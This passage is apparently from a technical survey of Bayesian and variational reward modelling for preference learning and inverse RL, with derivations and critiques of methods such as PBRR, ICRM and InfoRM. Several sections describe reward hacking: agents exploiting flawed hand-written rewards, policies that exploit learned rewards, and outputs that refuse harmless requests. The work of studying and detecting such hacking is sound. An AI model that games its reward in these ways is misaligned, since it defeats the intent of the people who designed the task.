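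QVIRL's advantage as an imitator depends on the task. On the video game Pong, it scored 19.7, against −5.2 for AVRIL and 20.0 for IQ-Learn, which learns only a point estimate. On Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 701, AVRIL 658 and IQ-Learn 740. In a simulated lunar landing, every method reached the expert's level by 15 demonstrations, though QVIRL needed fewer. So QVIRL's clearest gain over good point-estimate methods is in the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

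### When the reward itself is random

AVRIL and QVIRL treat the reward as fixed but unknown, so more data should narrow their distribution over it. DistIRL, the method in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026), also learns from demonstrations, but it uses a distribution to describe rewards that vary each time, such as an animal's dopamine response to the same behaviour. More data should not narrow that spread to zero.

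Matching average returns can't reveal this variation. Suppose the expert always gets a return of 1, while the learner gets 0 or 2 with equal probability. The averages are the same. DistIRL instead uses first-order stochastic dominance, which requires that for every threshold z, the expert is no more likely than the learner to get z or less. It measures violations as

∫ max(0, F_expert(z) − F_learner(z)) dz

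where F(z) is the probability of a return of z or less. In the example, the expert is certain to be at or below any threshold from 1 up to 2, while the learner has a 50% chance, so the violation is 0.5.

The method then minimises the average violation plus KL(q ‖ prior). This is the variational objective with a KL weight of 1 if the likelihood is defined as proportional to exp(−violation). Wu and colleagues chose this form because, they say, dominance provides no explicit probability model. Doubling the violation before taking the exponential would be equally legitimate and would halve the KL term's relative weight, so a weight of 1 has no special status here.

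In robot simulations that occasionally penalised risky movements, DistIRL achieved a return of 3,469 on a running task, compared with 3,540 for the expert and 2,828 for copying the expert's actions directly. On a hopping task, it achieved 886, compared with 892 for the expert and 346 for copying. The researchers also fitted DistIRL to 159 recordings of freely moving mice. The average inferred reward had a modest correlation of about 0.3 with measured dopamine, although the method used only behavioural data.

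The main ablation compared ways of matching returns. On a scale where the worst variant scores 0 and the best scores 1, replacing dominance with average matching cut performance from 1.00 to 0.22. The ablation didn't vary the KL term, so it doesn't measure how much the prior contributed. Wu and colleagues warn that a poor prior can bias the learned distribution. They used a standard normal prior for the robot tasks because they had no better information.

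### AVA, a version for language models

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies AVRIL's objective to text. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. One part of the network outputs a Q-value for every possible token, and another outputs the mean and spread of the reward at each point in the text. The method, AVA, has one version for demonstrations (AVA-d) and one for comparisons (AVA-p).

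AVA-p makes the tokens of chosen responses more likely and those of rejected responses less likely, and keeps AVRIL's KL term and soft constraint. It also maximises σ(Δ), where Δ is the gap between the mean rewards at the ends of the two responses, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss uses log σ(Δ). When the model ranks a pair wrongly by a margin of 3, the slope of σ(Δ) is only 0.05, compared with 0.95 for log σ(Δ), so this part of the objective does little to correct serious mistakes.

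The derivation of AVA-p also has a less rigorous step. Its Bayesian form contains log(1 − p), which is at most zero, where p is the probability of the rejected responses. The training objective instead uses −log p, which grows without bound as p approaches zero. AVA-p is therefore better described as an objective inspired by Bayesian inference than as an approximation to a posterior.

Cai and colleagues trained two small models and measured how often the chosen response scored higher:

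| Method | Harmless (GPT-2 / BART) | Helpful (GPT-2 / BART) | Summaries (GPT-2 / BART) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.0% / 69.0% | 69.4% / 67.6% | 59.3% / 59.3% |
| AVA-p | 70.3% / 72.3% | 72.4% / 74.8% | 61.8% / 64.3% |
| AVA-p without the KL term and soft constraint | 69.5% / 67.5% | 68.9% / 65.4% | 59.0% / 58.5% |

AVA-p beat Bradley-Terry in all six cases, by 0.3 to 7.3 points, but fell below it in all six when the KL term and soft constraint were both removed. This suggests the two terms matter, but removing them together can't separate the effect of the prior from that of the constraint. The ablation table may also be unreliable, because two pairs of different variants have identical results to two decimal places in five of six columns, which is unlikely unless someone copied the numbers or ran the same code twice.

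The policies differed less than the reward models. After reinforcement learning on helpfulness, AVA-p's policy tied with the Bradley-Terry policy in 97.2% of judged comparisons, won 1.8% and lost 1.0%. On summaries, it won 18.5% and lost 15.2%.

### Holding the spread up with a floor

Some reward models predict a spread without a full KL term. In *PEARL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) do this for robot tasks with unreliable preference labels. They collect comparisons on one task, such as pressing a button, match the recorded movements to those of a new task, such as opening a drawer, and transfer the labels. About 75% of the transferred labels are correct.

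Their reward model gives every step a Gaussian reward. It fits the comparisons once with the mean rewards and again with random samples from the Gaussians. Wide distributions raise the sampled loss, so training would shrink the variance almost to zero. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add

α · max(0, η − ½ ln(2πeσ²))

where σ is the step's spread and the logarithmic expression is the entropy of the Gaussian, a measure of its width. This penalty is a floor. It pushes the spread up while the entropy is below η and disappears above it, whereas the KL formula also penalises distributions that are too wide.

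A floor of η = 1 corresponds to a spread of 0.66. The experiments set η to 100, which would require a spread of about 6 × 10⁴² if the formula applies to each step as printed. No model would reach that, so the penalty would never switch off and would keep widening the distributions with constant strength. If the code instead sums the entropy over a segment of 50 steps, the required spread is a more reasonable 1.8 per step. The printed version would explain why changing η from 50 to 200 on one task made little difference, because η only adds a constant to the loss while the entropy is below the floor.

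With transferred labels, policies succeeded 78.1% of the time using Gaussian rewards and 71.2% using ordinary ones, averaged over ten pairs of tasks. With correct labels and ordinary rewards, the rate was 83.8%. The Gaussian model also performed better when up to 30% of the labels were deliberately flipped. All the reported Gaussian runs used the floor, so the gain can be attributed only to the design as a whole.

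### What comparisons cannot determine about the spread

A floor keeps the spread above zero, but it doesn't make the predicted values correct. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that comparisons alone can't determine them. They use the spread to represent disagreement: each output has a utility that varies from person to person, with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability of preferring the first output to the second is

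Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same part as σ. Take means of 1.2 and 0.4 and spreads of 0.6 and 0.8. The denominator is 1, so the probability is Φ(0.8) ≈ 79%. Multiplying all four numbers by 10 gives 8/10 inside the brackets and the same 79%. Comparisons therefore leave the overall scale open as well as the zero point, however many there are. If engineers add a KL term toward a standard normal, the prior picks a scale, and the reported spread partly reflects that choice.

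Fang and colleagues fix both with extra labels on single outputs. Each label records whether an output's utility exceeds two thresholds, called anchors, which divide outputs roughly into bad, normal and good. Suppose the anchors are −1 and 1, and an output exceeds the lower one 90% of the time and the upper one 40% of the time. The matching points on the normal curve are 1.28 and −0.25, so

(r + 1)/s = 1.28 and (r − 1)/s = −0.25

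Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2/s = 1.53, so s ≈ 1.30 and r ≈ 0.67. The training loss is the preference loss plus λ times the loss on the anchor labels.

This argument requires anchor labels that vary as people's preferences do. In the experiments, the labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges. A scorer that gives each output one fixed number provides no direct evidence of how much people disagree about that output. The fitted spread may instead reflect how hard the scorer's number is to predict from the output.

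A 3-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3 reached 79.4% accuracy on RewardBench with Bradley-Terry, 78.7% with the Gaussian model without anchors, and between 79.9% and 83.8% with anchors. When the training data was MultiPref instead, RewardBench accuracy rose from 71.7% to as much as 82.1%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the same models scored below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%, with 58.2% for anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 56.3% for anchors from the existing reward model. The baselines were not trained on the anchor labels, so some of the improvement may come from copying a stronger judge.

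The spread did help select outputs. The researchers sampled several responses per prompt, chose one with their reward model and scored it with a larger reward model. Ranking responses by a low quantile of the predicted reward, which penalises a wide spread, gave better choices than ranking by a high quantile. During policy training, the Gaussian model without anchors soon led to reward hacking, while the anchored models stayed stable.

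### A hand-written reward as the prior

A standard normal prior contains no information about the task. Engineers often know more than that and can write down a rough reward, but they may struggle to say how uncertain they are about each part of it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, therefore ask for a single hand-written reward and learn a correction g from comparisons of whole trajectories. Their method is called PBRR, and its reward is

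r = r_written + g

The Gaussian KL formula suggests how to penalise the correction. If the prior has mean m₀ and both distributions have the same fixed spread s₀, the divergence is (m − m₀)²/(2s₀²). With the hand-written reward as m₀, this is a squared penalty on g. PBRR applies such a penalty selectively, after checking which comparisons the hand-written reward already ranks correctly:

- For pairs that it ranks correctly, one term penalises g² for both trajectories, so a reward that already works stays as it was.
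- For pairs that it ranks wrongly, the other term penalises g² only for the trajectory that people preferred.

Suppose the hand-written reward gives trajectory A 5 and trajectory B 3, but people prefer B. To put B ahead by 1, the correction can subtract 3 from A or add 3 to B. Only the addition is penalised, by 9 times the penalty weight, so the method tends to lower the reward of bad behaviour. This suits hand-written rewards that score bad behaviour too highly, such as one that rewards a racing agent for each checkpoint and so encourages it to circle the same few forever.

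These penalties aren't strictly a prior, because which trajectories they cover depends on the labels. They also apply to the total correction over a trajectory, so adding 10 to one step and subtracting 10 from another incurs no penalty if the method doesn't discount later steps. The weights of both terms decrease over successive rounds of data collection so that the comparisons can eventually override a mistaken assumption about the hand-written reward.

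Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on simulated pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small gardening task. They generated the preference labels from each task's true reward. The hand-written rewards had serious faults. In the traffic task, for example, maximising average speed led the controlled cars to block an on-ramp so that other vehicles couldn't merge. In each round, PBRR compared trajectories from the current policy with those from a reference policy. In all four tasks, it matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from scratch.

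Removing both penalties and keeping only the preference loss made training less stable and lowered the true return in every task. People often preferred the reference policy's trajectory to one that exploited the reward, and without the penalties the fitted correction raised the reward for the reference policy's own mistakes. The formulas suggest that the penalty on preferred trajectories in wrongly ranked pairs directly discourages such increases, while the penalty on correctly ranked pairs keeps the correction from spreading to behaviour that the hand-written reward already handles.

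The results come from three random seeds per task. The method of choosing comparisons also matters, since adding the two penalties to other reward-repair methods matched PBRR's efficiency only in the traffic task. The insulin task violated the assumption behind the penalties because the hand-written reward gave too little reward to expensive treatments that helped patients. PBRR still did best there, but training the policy for much longer on the repaired reward eventually lowered the true return.

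## Divergence penalties toward a prior over preference probabilities

Engineers can put a prior on the preference probability z, the chance that a person prefers the first of two outputs, instead of on rewards. Since z is a single number between 0 and 1, the penalised loss for one pair has an exact solution. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) uses such a prior in a method called Variational In-Context Reward Modeling (ICRM).

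"In-context" means the model reads example comparisons, called demonstrations, before it scores an output. Each demonstration has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. If the chosen responses are all cautious, the model should score cautious outputs highly without further training.

### The Beta distribution and the loss

ICRM describes its belief about z with a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

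z^(α−1) · (1 − z)^(β−1)

α and β act as counts of evidence for and against the first output. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every probability is equally plausible. The mean is μ = α/(α + β), and the concentration τ = α + β measures how narrow the distribution is. With a mean of 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.09 at τ = 10 and 0.03 at τ = 100.

The network gives each output a score and a second number, e, for the strength of the evidence. The model then sets

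μ = σ(Δ) and τ = softplus(e₁) + softplus(e₂) + 1

where softplus(e) = log(1 + exp(e)) is always positive. The mean is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability, and τ is the new part. If a person chose the first output, the loss is

−E_q[log z] + λ · KL(q ‖ Beta(α₀, β₀))

where q is the model's Beta distribution and Beta(α₀, β₀) is the prior. This is the variational objective for a single preference probability. The first part equals ψ(τ) − ψ(μτ), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function.

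Without the KL term, the loss keeps falling as confidence grows without limit. At μ = 0.9, the first part of the loss is 0.111 for τ = 10 and 0.106 for τ = 100, and it approaches the Bradley-Terry loss of 0.105 as τ grows. Raising μ toward 1 lowers this part further.

### The exact optimum

Writing out the KL divergence and combining the logarithms turns the loss into

λ · E_q[log q(z) − log(p(z) · z^(1/λ))]

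where p is the prior density. Multiplying a Beta(α₀, β₀) density by z^(1/λ) gives, up to a constant, the density of Beta(α₀ + 1/λ, β₀). The loss is therefore λ times the KL divergence from q to that distribution, plus a constant, and it is lowest when the two are equal. This gives the theorem of Hong, Tang and Wang:

μ* = (α₀ + 1/λ) / (α₀ + β₀ + 1/λ)

τ* = α₀ + β₀ + 1/λ

With the uniform prior, α₀ = β₀ = 1, the optimal mean is 0.67 at λ = 1, 0.75 at λ = 0.5 and 0.92 at λ = 0.1, because a single label counts as 1/λ wins. The mean at λ = 1 matches Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success after s successes in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2). One success in one trial gives 2/3.

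Joo, Chung and Seo (2020), in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability*, had already found this optimum for classifiers, and ICRM's loss builds on theirs. They also show that changing λ amounts to changing the strength of the prior. A uniform prior with λ = 0.1 gives the same mean, 0.92, as a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior with λ = 1. But τ* is 12 with the uniform prior and 1.2 with the other, so the reported confidence differs tenfold for the same predicted preference. They preferred the uniform prior because the gradients become very large when α or β is close to zero.

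If a single label were the only information about a pair, a sensible estimate of the chance that the next labeller agrees would be 72.6%, the agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers. The formula gives that value at λ ≈ 0.6, but ICRM worked best at λ = 0.1. One likely reason is that a network also learns about a pair from similar pairs, so it needs less weight on the prior. ICRM's training data, from Skywork, may also contain clearer preferences than InstructGPT's.

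The paper's appendix examines how strongly the penalty discourages near-certain predictions. As μ approaches 1 with τ fixed, the penalty pushes the score gap down with a slope of about λβ₀/(τ(1 − μ)), which grows without limit. At μ = 0.99, τ = 12 and λ = 0.1, the downward slope is 0.75, while the label's upward slope is only 0.01. The penalty's effect is much weaker if the network raises τ at the same time. With a uniform prior and β held at 1, the penalty's slope never exceeds λ, however wide the gap becomes. An optimum still exists because the label's upward slope approaches zero.

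### When people disagree

Hong, Tang and Wang state their theorem for one label, but its derivation extends to pairs on which people disagree. Suppose a share p of people prefer the first output. The average loss is

−p · E_q[log z] − (1 − p) · E_q[log(1 − z)] + λ · KL(q ‖ Beta(α₀, β₀))

The same rearrangement now multiplies the prior by z^(p/λ) · (1 − z)^((1−p)/λ). The optimum is Beta(α₀ + p/λ, β₀ + (1 − p)/λ), so

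μ* = (α₀ + p/λ) / (α₀ + β₀ + 1/λ)

This formula does not appear in the ICRM paper, but it is a special case of a theorem that Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove for a wider class of losses. With a uniform prior it gives these fitted probabilities:

| λ | Wins per label | 100% prefer the first | 90% | 60% | τ* |
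|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 63% | 53% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 75% | 70% | 55% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 92% | 83% | 58% | 12 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99% | 89% | 60% | 102 |

The bias in the fitted probability, μ* − p, equals λ(1 − 2p)/(1 + 2λ). For p = 0.9, it is −0.27 at λ = 1 and −0.07 at λ = 0.1. The average preference loss on such a pair is 0.325 when the fitted probability is exactly 0.9, 0.343 at λ = 0.1, and 0.511 at λ = 1, so large weights reduce the preference likelihood far more than small ones.

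Label smoothing with ε = λ/(1 + 2λ), or 0.083 at λ = 0.1, would produce exactly these means. If a network could set the preference for every pair freely, the Beta prior would therefore have the same effect on the fitted preferences as this one-line change to the labels, and would add only τ.

Testing the formula requires several labels per pair. ICRM's training data contain only a winner and a loser for each pair, but Fang and colleagues used MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, four public datasets from which one can estimate p.

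### What the concentration measures

The optimal τ is the same for every p. It also doesn't depend on how many people judged the pair, because the loss adds a new KL term with every label. Joo and colleagues criticise label smoothing for ignoring the number of observations, and argue that a Beta-type prior fades as labels accumulate. That is true if the code adds the KL term once per pair. Their training loss adds it once per example, so the advantage disappears when the same input occurs repeatedly. At λ = 1 with a uniform prior, the two ways of counting give:

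| Record | Penalty with every label | Penalty once per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 67%, τ = 3 | 67%, τ = 3 |
| 3 of 3 | 67%, τ = 3 | 80%, τ = 5 |
| 85 of 100 | 62%, τ = 3 | 84%, τ = 102 |

Only the right-hand column behaves like a posterior. A hundred labels make it narrow, and the output with more evidence ranks higher.

ICRM is a form of evidential deep learning, in which one network outputs a distribution over probabilities, and critics have raised this problem for all such methods. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that the loss applies a prior to each training example, so the prior's influence does not shrink as the dataset grows. They prove that if λ is too small, the output distribution shows no uncertainty after any number of observations, and if λ is too large, the uncertainty remains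 however many observations there are.

Their simulation fits the argument less well. For a fair coin at λ = 1, the entropy of the fitted distribution fell from 8.19 bits after 100 tosses to 3.22 bits after 100,000. That is a drop of 1.66 bits per tenfold increase in data, the rate at which an ordinary posterior narrows. They therefore seem to have counted the penalty once for the whole sample, as in the right-hand column above.

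*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) compared the distributions that trained networks produced with a reference distribution. At several sample sizes, the reported uncertainty was arbitrary and depended closely on λ. Shen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and suggest that these methods succeed mainly at recognising unfamiliar inputs. They propose training several models on resampled data, then teaching one network to reproduce the variation among them. This takes more computation, but the variation depends on the data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to search-engine clicks, accepts the criticism and treats the predicted spread as a useful heuristic.

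ICRM tries to make τ informative by lowering the weight as the number of demonstrations N grows:

λ(N) = λ/N

Each label then counts as N/λ wins. At λ = 0.1, the optimum is μ* = 0.92 and τ* = 12 with one demonstration, and μ* = 0.994 and τ* = 162 with 16. Hong, Tang and Wang report that the trained model's τ rises with the number of demonstrations and that its range is widest at λ = 0.1. But the schedule rewards this increase during training whether or not the demonstrations agree. Bengs and colleagues had considered a weight that falls as data accumulate, and objected that it again controls the learner's uncertainty from outside.

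### Experiments with and without the penalty

Hong, Tang and Wang trained ICRM with between 1 and 16 demonstrations per example. Its average accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64. A Bradley-Terry model scored 70.2% without demonstrations, and adding 64 to its input lowered its score to 67.8%. ICRM's main benefit is therefore flexibility. When the researchers reversed the labels in a safety dataset, so that the harmful response counted as correct, ICRM reached 88.4% with 32 demonstrations. The Bradley-Terry model, whose preferences are fixed, scored 12.8%. The researchers acknowledge that others could misuse this ability and recommend restricting access to unsafe demonstrations.

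To isolate the KL term, they trained four versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same data with the same demonstrations. They then reversed a share of the demonstrations, from none to all in steps of 10%, and counted how often the model sided with the reversed preference on new pairs. The calibration error is the average difference between the two shares:

| Training loss | 4 demonstrations | 16 | 32 |
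|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| ICRM without KL | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ICRM, fixed KL weight of 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ICRM, KL weight of λ/N | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Without the KL term, ICRM does about as well as Bradley-Terry, as expected, because its loss approaches the Bradley-Terry loss when τ is large. Adding the KL term clearly improves results at every context size. It also improves the trade-off between answering benign requests and refusing harmful ones. The area under the best attainable trade-off curve (at most 1) was 0.93 for Bradley-Terry with 32 demonstrations, 0.98 for ICRM with the fixed KL weight and 0.99 with the decreasing one.

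The falling weight helped only with longer contexts and was worse than the fixed weight at four demonstrations. The two weights also differ in the overall strength of the penalty. If the five training context sizes were equally common, the falling weight averaged about 0.04, so a fixed weight of 0.04 would have been a fairer comparison.

The calibration error measures how the model's choices are distributed across pairs and doesn't use the probabilities it predicts for them. Suppose 30% of the demonstrations are reversed and the model correctly gives the majority preference a probability of 70% on every new pair. It would choose the majority preference every time, so it would follow the reversed preference on 0% of pairs instead of 30% and get an error of 0.30. A model that always followed the majority would average about 0.2, and one that chose at random would average 0.27. Bradley-Terry's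 results are close to the random figure, and the best ICRM result, 0.10, is better than a model could achieve by always following the majority. The table therefore shows that the KL term helps the model respond gradually to a mixed set of demonstrations, but not whether μ matches the rates at which people choose.

Shrinkage alone also can't explain the gains, because uniform shrinkage leaves the model's choices unchanged. The KL term must have altered which features of the demonstrations the network learned to use, an effect the theorem doesn't describe.

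The researchers also trained with the weight λ set to 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Smaller values gave higher μ and τ, in line with the formula. On a set of moral dilemmas, the version with λ = 0.1 had the lowest calibration error of the model and weight combinations they compared. Its error fell from 0.099 with 8 demonstrations to 0.076 with 64. They chose the model and weight using this same test, so both figures are somewhat optimistic.

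### Training a policy on mathematics

For reinforcement learning, ICRM has to turn its two outputs into one reward. Hong, Tang and Wang multiply them:

reward = softplus(e) × score

They describe this as a heuristic, and one weakness is that the product depends on the constant C(x), which comparisons do not determine. Suppose one response has a score of 1 and an evidence multiplier of 1, while another has a score of 0.5 and a multiplier of 3. The rewards are 1 and 1.5, so the second response ranks higher. Subtracting 2 from both scores changes none of the fitted preferences, but the rewards become −1 and −4.5, and the first response ranks higher. GRPO, which the researchers used for training, cannot undo this by normalising the rewards, because the constant has already been multiplied by a different number for each response. A centring term on the scores would reduce the problem.

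They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, giving ICRM eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to other problems as demonstrations. They then tested the policies on MATH500, a set of 500 problems:

| Reward during training | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.2% |
| Check against the correct answer | 50.4% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 51.4% |
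| ICRM, λ = 0.5 | 50.2% |
| ICRM, λ = 0.1 | 53.8% |

ICRM leads Bradley-Terry by 2.4 points, or 12 problems. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the gap could be due to chance. In the first version of the paper, the answer check scored slightly higher than Bradley-Terry, 45.0% to 44.6%, but the later version reverses that order. The reward models also differed in more than their loss, since ICRM used a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, while the Bradley-Terry model was a Llama with 8 billion and saw no demonstrations.

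Graded scores might explain some of the learned reward's advantage over checking the answers. GRPO compares eight attempts at each problem. If all eight are right or all are wrong, checking gives them equal rewards and the policy learns nothing from them, but a graded reward still separates them.

The policies trained with the two ICRM weights scored 3.6 points apart, although their rewards correlated with correctness almost equally well before policy training (0.691 for λ = 0.1 and 0.685 for λ = 0.5). Bradley-Terry's reward had a lower correlation, 0.663, but its policy outscored the one trained with λ = 0.5. These results are weak evidence for any particular weight.

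The paper presents the KL term as a way to reduce over-optimisation, but its theory concerns overfitting to the training pairs. The mathematics run also doesn't show whether the term reduces over-optimisation, because final accuracy alone isn't enough to detect it.

### Shared parameters and the pull toward indifference

The theorem assumes that μ and τ can be optimized separately for each pair, but a network computes both from outputs that share parameters. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, with one label each. At λ = 0.1, the optimal gap for each pair under the theorem is log 11 ≈ 2.40. But the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two, so it would be 4.80 if those were both 2.40. The three gaps therefore can't all be optimal, and training has to find a compromise between them.

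Sharing also changes the meaning of p. If a network can't tell a group of pairs apart, their labels act like repeated labels on one pair, and p is the fraction of those labels that favour the first output. Conflicting labels already make the model less confident, and the prior reduces its confidence further.

The uniform prior has a mean of 50%, so it makes indifference the default. That may suit two equally good answers to a casual question, but it is less suitable when one answer to a medical question is dangerous. Even if everyone rejects the dangerous answer, the fitted preference for the safe one stops at 92% when λ = 0.1. Collecting more labels helped with the once-per-output ridge penalty, but it would not help here, because each new label adds its own KL term. Only a smaller weight, or counting the penalty once per pair, removes the limit.

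Hong, Tang and Wang suggest building a more informative prior from several preference models' votes or from simulated users, but its mistakes would be just as persistent. With a Beta(8, 2) prior and λ = 1, the fitted probability for the first output is 73% even if every label favours the second. At λ = 0.1 it falls to 40%, which correctly puts the second output ahead.

*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) argues that pulling a distribution toward the uniform prior confuses uncertainty with a lack of preference. It suggests penalising only the concentration, so that a model can strongly favour one answer with little evidence. In ICRM this would reduce the bias but not remove it. With τ held at 12, a 90% preference would give a fitted mean of 87%, compared with 83% under the KL term at λ = 0.1. With unanimous labels, however, nothing would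 keep the mean below 100% or the score gap finite.

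## Divergence penalties on the model's internal representation

The methods described so far put their priors on scores or preference probabilities. Others put the KL penalty on a hidden variable, an intermediate vector that the network uses to compute the score. In one use, the penalty limits how much information about the text can reach the score. In another, the hidden variable describes the person choosing, so the same output can score differently for different people.

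### The information bottleneck

An ordinary reward model computes its score from a vector with thousands of coordinates, which leaves room for details that happen to match the training labels. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a much smaller vector. For each text, a language model outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian for each of K coordinates, with K = 128 in the best version. A small second network g then computes the score from a vector s sampled from these Gaussians.

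The training objective uses mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and learning the result of a fair coin toss gives 0.69 nats. Let X be the text, S the hidden vector and Y the human choice. Miao and colleagues want S to be informative about Y while holding little else about X, so they maximise

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

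Here β is the weight on the auxiliary term, not the KL weight in policy training. The second quantity is the information S contains about the text beyond what can be inferred from the choice. Nobody can compute either quantity exactly for a language model, so the derivation replaces each with a bound.

For the first, take any model that predicts Y from S. Its average log-likelihood can't exceed that of a perfect predictor, so

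I(S; Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log P(Y | s)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the choice before seeing S. It doesn't depend on the network, so raising the preference likelihood raises the bound. For the second quantity, S depends only on the text, which gives

I(X; S | Y) = I(X; S) − I(S; Y) ≤ I(X; S)

I(X; S) is the average KL divergence between the distribution of s for one text and the distribution of s over all texts. The latter is unknown, but putting a standard normal in its place can only increase the average. The loss for a pair is then

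−log σ(g(s⁺) − g(s⁻)) + β · [KL(p(s | x⁺) ‖ N(0, I)) + KL(p(s | x⁻) ‖ N(0, I))]

where x⁺ is the prompt with the chosen output and x⁻ is the prompt with the rejected one. Each KL term is the Gaussian formula from earlier, summed over the K coordinates.

Because of the second bound, the final loss penalizes all the information S holds about the text, whereas the original objective penalized only information unrelated to the choice. Training therefore keeps useful information only if it lowers the preference loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

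The penalty depends on how precisely a coordinate encodes information about the text. Suppose the coordinate's mean varies across texts with variance v and its standard deviation is always s. Shrinking the mean and standard deviation by the same factor loses no information, because g can scale the result back up, so the precision depends only on the ratio v/s². For a given ratio, the smallest possible penalty is ½ ln(1 + v/s²) nats per output, which is 0.35 for a ratio of 1 and 1.42 for a ratio of 16.

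Unlike a ridge penalty, the divergence penalty doesn't limit the score gap directly, but the random noise limits it indirectly. If two outputs have means of +m and −m and each has a standard deviation of m, their sampled values come out in the wrong order about 8% of the time. Multiplying the scores by a large constant would greatly increase the loss on those errors.

### What the bottleneck discards

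Whether a feature is worth its cost depends on how often it matters. Suppose some outputs contain a dangerous error, and people always reject an output with the error in favour of one without it. Suppose also that the model has no other way to tell such outputs apart. Recording exactly whether the error is present takes at least as many nats as the uncertainty about it, for both outputs in every pair. The saving is 0.69 on each pair where exactly one output has the error. At β = 0.1, the averages per pair are:

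| Outputs with the error | Lowest possible cost | Saving in preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.139 | 0.347 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0112 | 0.0137 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0014 |

A perfect record of the rarest error isn't worth keeping, even though people agree completely about that error. Losing the record would lower accuracy by about 0.1 points, too little to detect with an ordinary test set. The order of the rows is more reliable than the exact figures, because a real network can share coordinates between features and a Gaussian code uses more information than this minimum.

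Miao and colleagues instead want to remove features, such as length, that correlate with the labels but aren't what people care about. The derivation gives no reason to expect this, because if longer outputs won more often in the training data, length is informative about Y, and one coordinate is enough to store it. Nevertheless, policies trained with InfoRM produced much shorter responses than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, so the method seems to reduce the reliance on length for some reason outside the theory.

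### InfoRM's results

Miao and colleagues first ran a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Training a policy against an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter reward model led to over-optimisation. With InfoRM, the judge's score and the smaller model's score both kept rising, even after the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels. With the ordinary reward model, adding a KL penalty to policy training helped up to a weight of 0.001, but stronger penalties made the final policy worse.

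They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on human preferences and used GPT-4 as the judge. On prompts that ask for help, the InfoRM policy won 54.5% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 12.0%. Against an ordinary reward model with a tuned KL penalty, it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. WARM, which averages the parameters of several reward models, came closest to InfoRM's results. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, InfoRM won 30.3% of comparisons with WARM and lost 29.2%.

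Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended the tests to four language models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Averaging their accuracy figures over the four gives:

| Test set | Ordinary reward model | InfoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (same source as training data) | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| Harmlessness (same source as training data) | 72.4% | 73.0% |
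| RewardBench | 70.3% | 72.6% |
| RM-Bench | 62.6% | 63.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 46.6% | 49.3% |
| HelpSteer | 59.3% | 61.6% |

InfoRM scored higher in all 16 combinations of language model and unfamiliar test set, while the two methods were about equal on familiar data. A term that removes accidental details should produce this pattern, because those details help only on data like the training set. The average gain was a modest 2.0 points, however, and the largest gain, 6.2 points for Llama 2 on TruthfulQA, raised that average noticeably.

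Even with the bottleneck, a penalty during policy training still helped. Without one, the InfoRM policy based on Qwen2.5 won 29.7% and lost 37.8% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. Miao and colleagues report that some reward hacking remained on this kind of data. They found that outputs GPT-4 labelled as hacked, for instance because they were repetitive or refused harmless requests, had InfoRM hidden vectors far from those of outputs generated before reinforcement learning. An ordinary reward model's hidden vectors didn't separate such outputs reliably. Miao and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of this distance from the reward, after adjusting for how much each direction normally varies. This improved the Qwen2.5 result to 33.9% wins and 27.1% losses.

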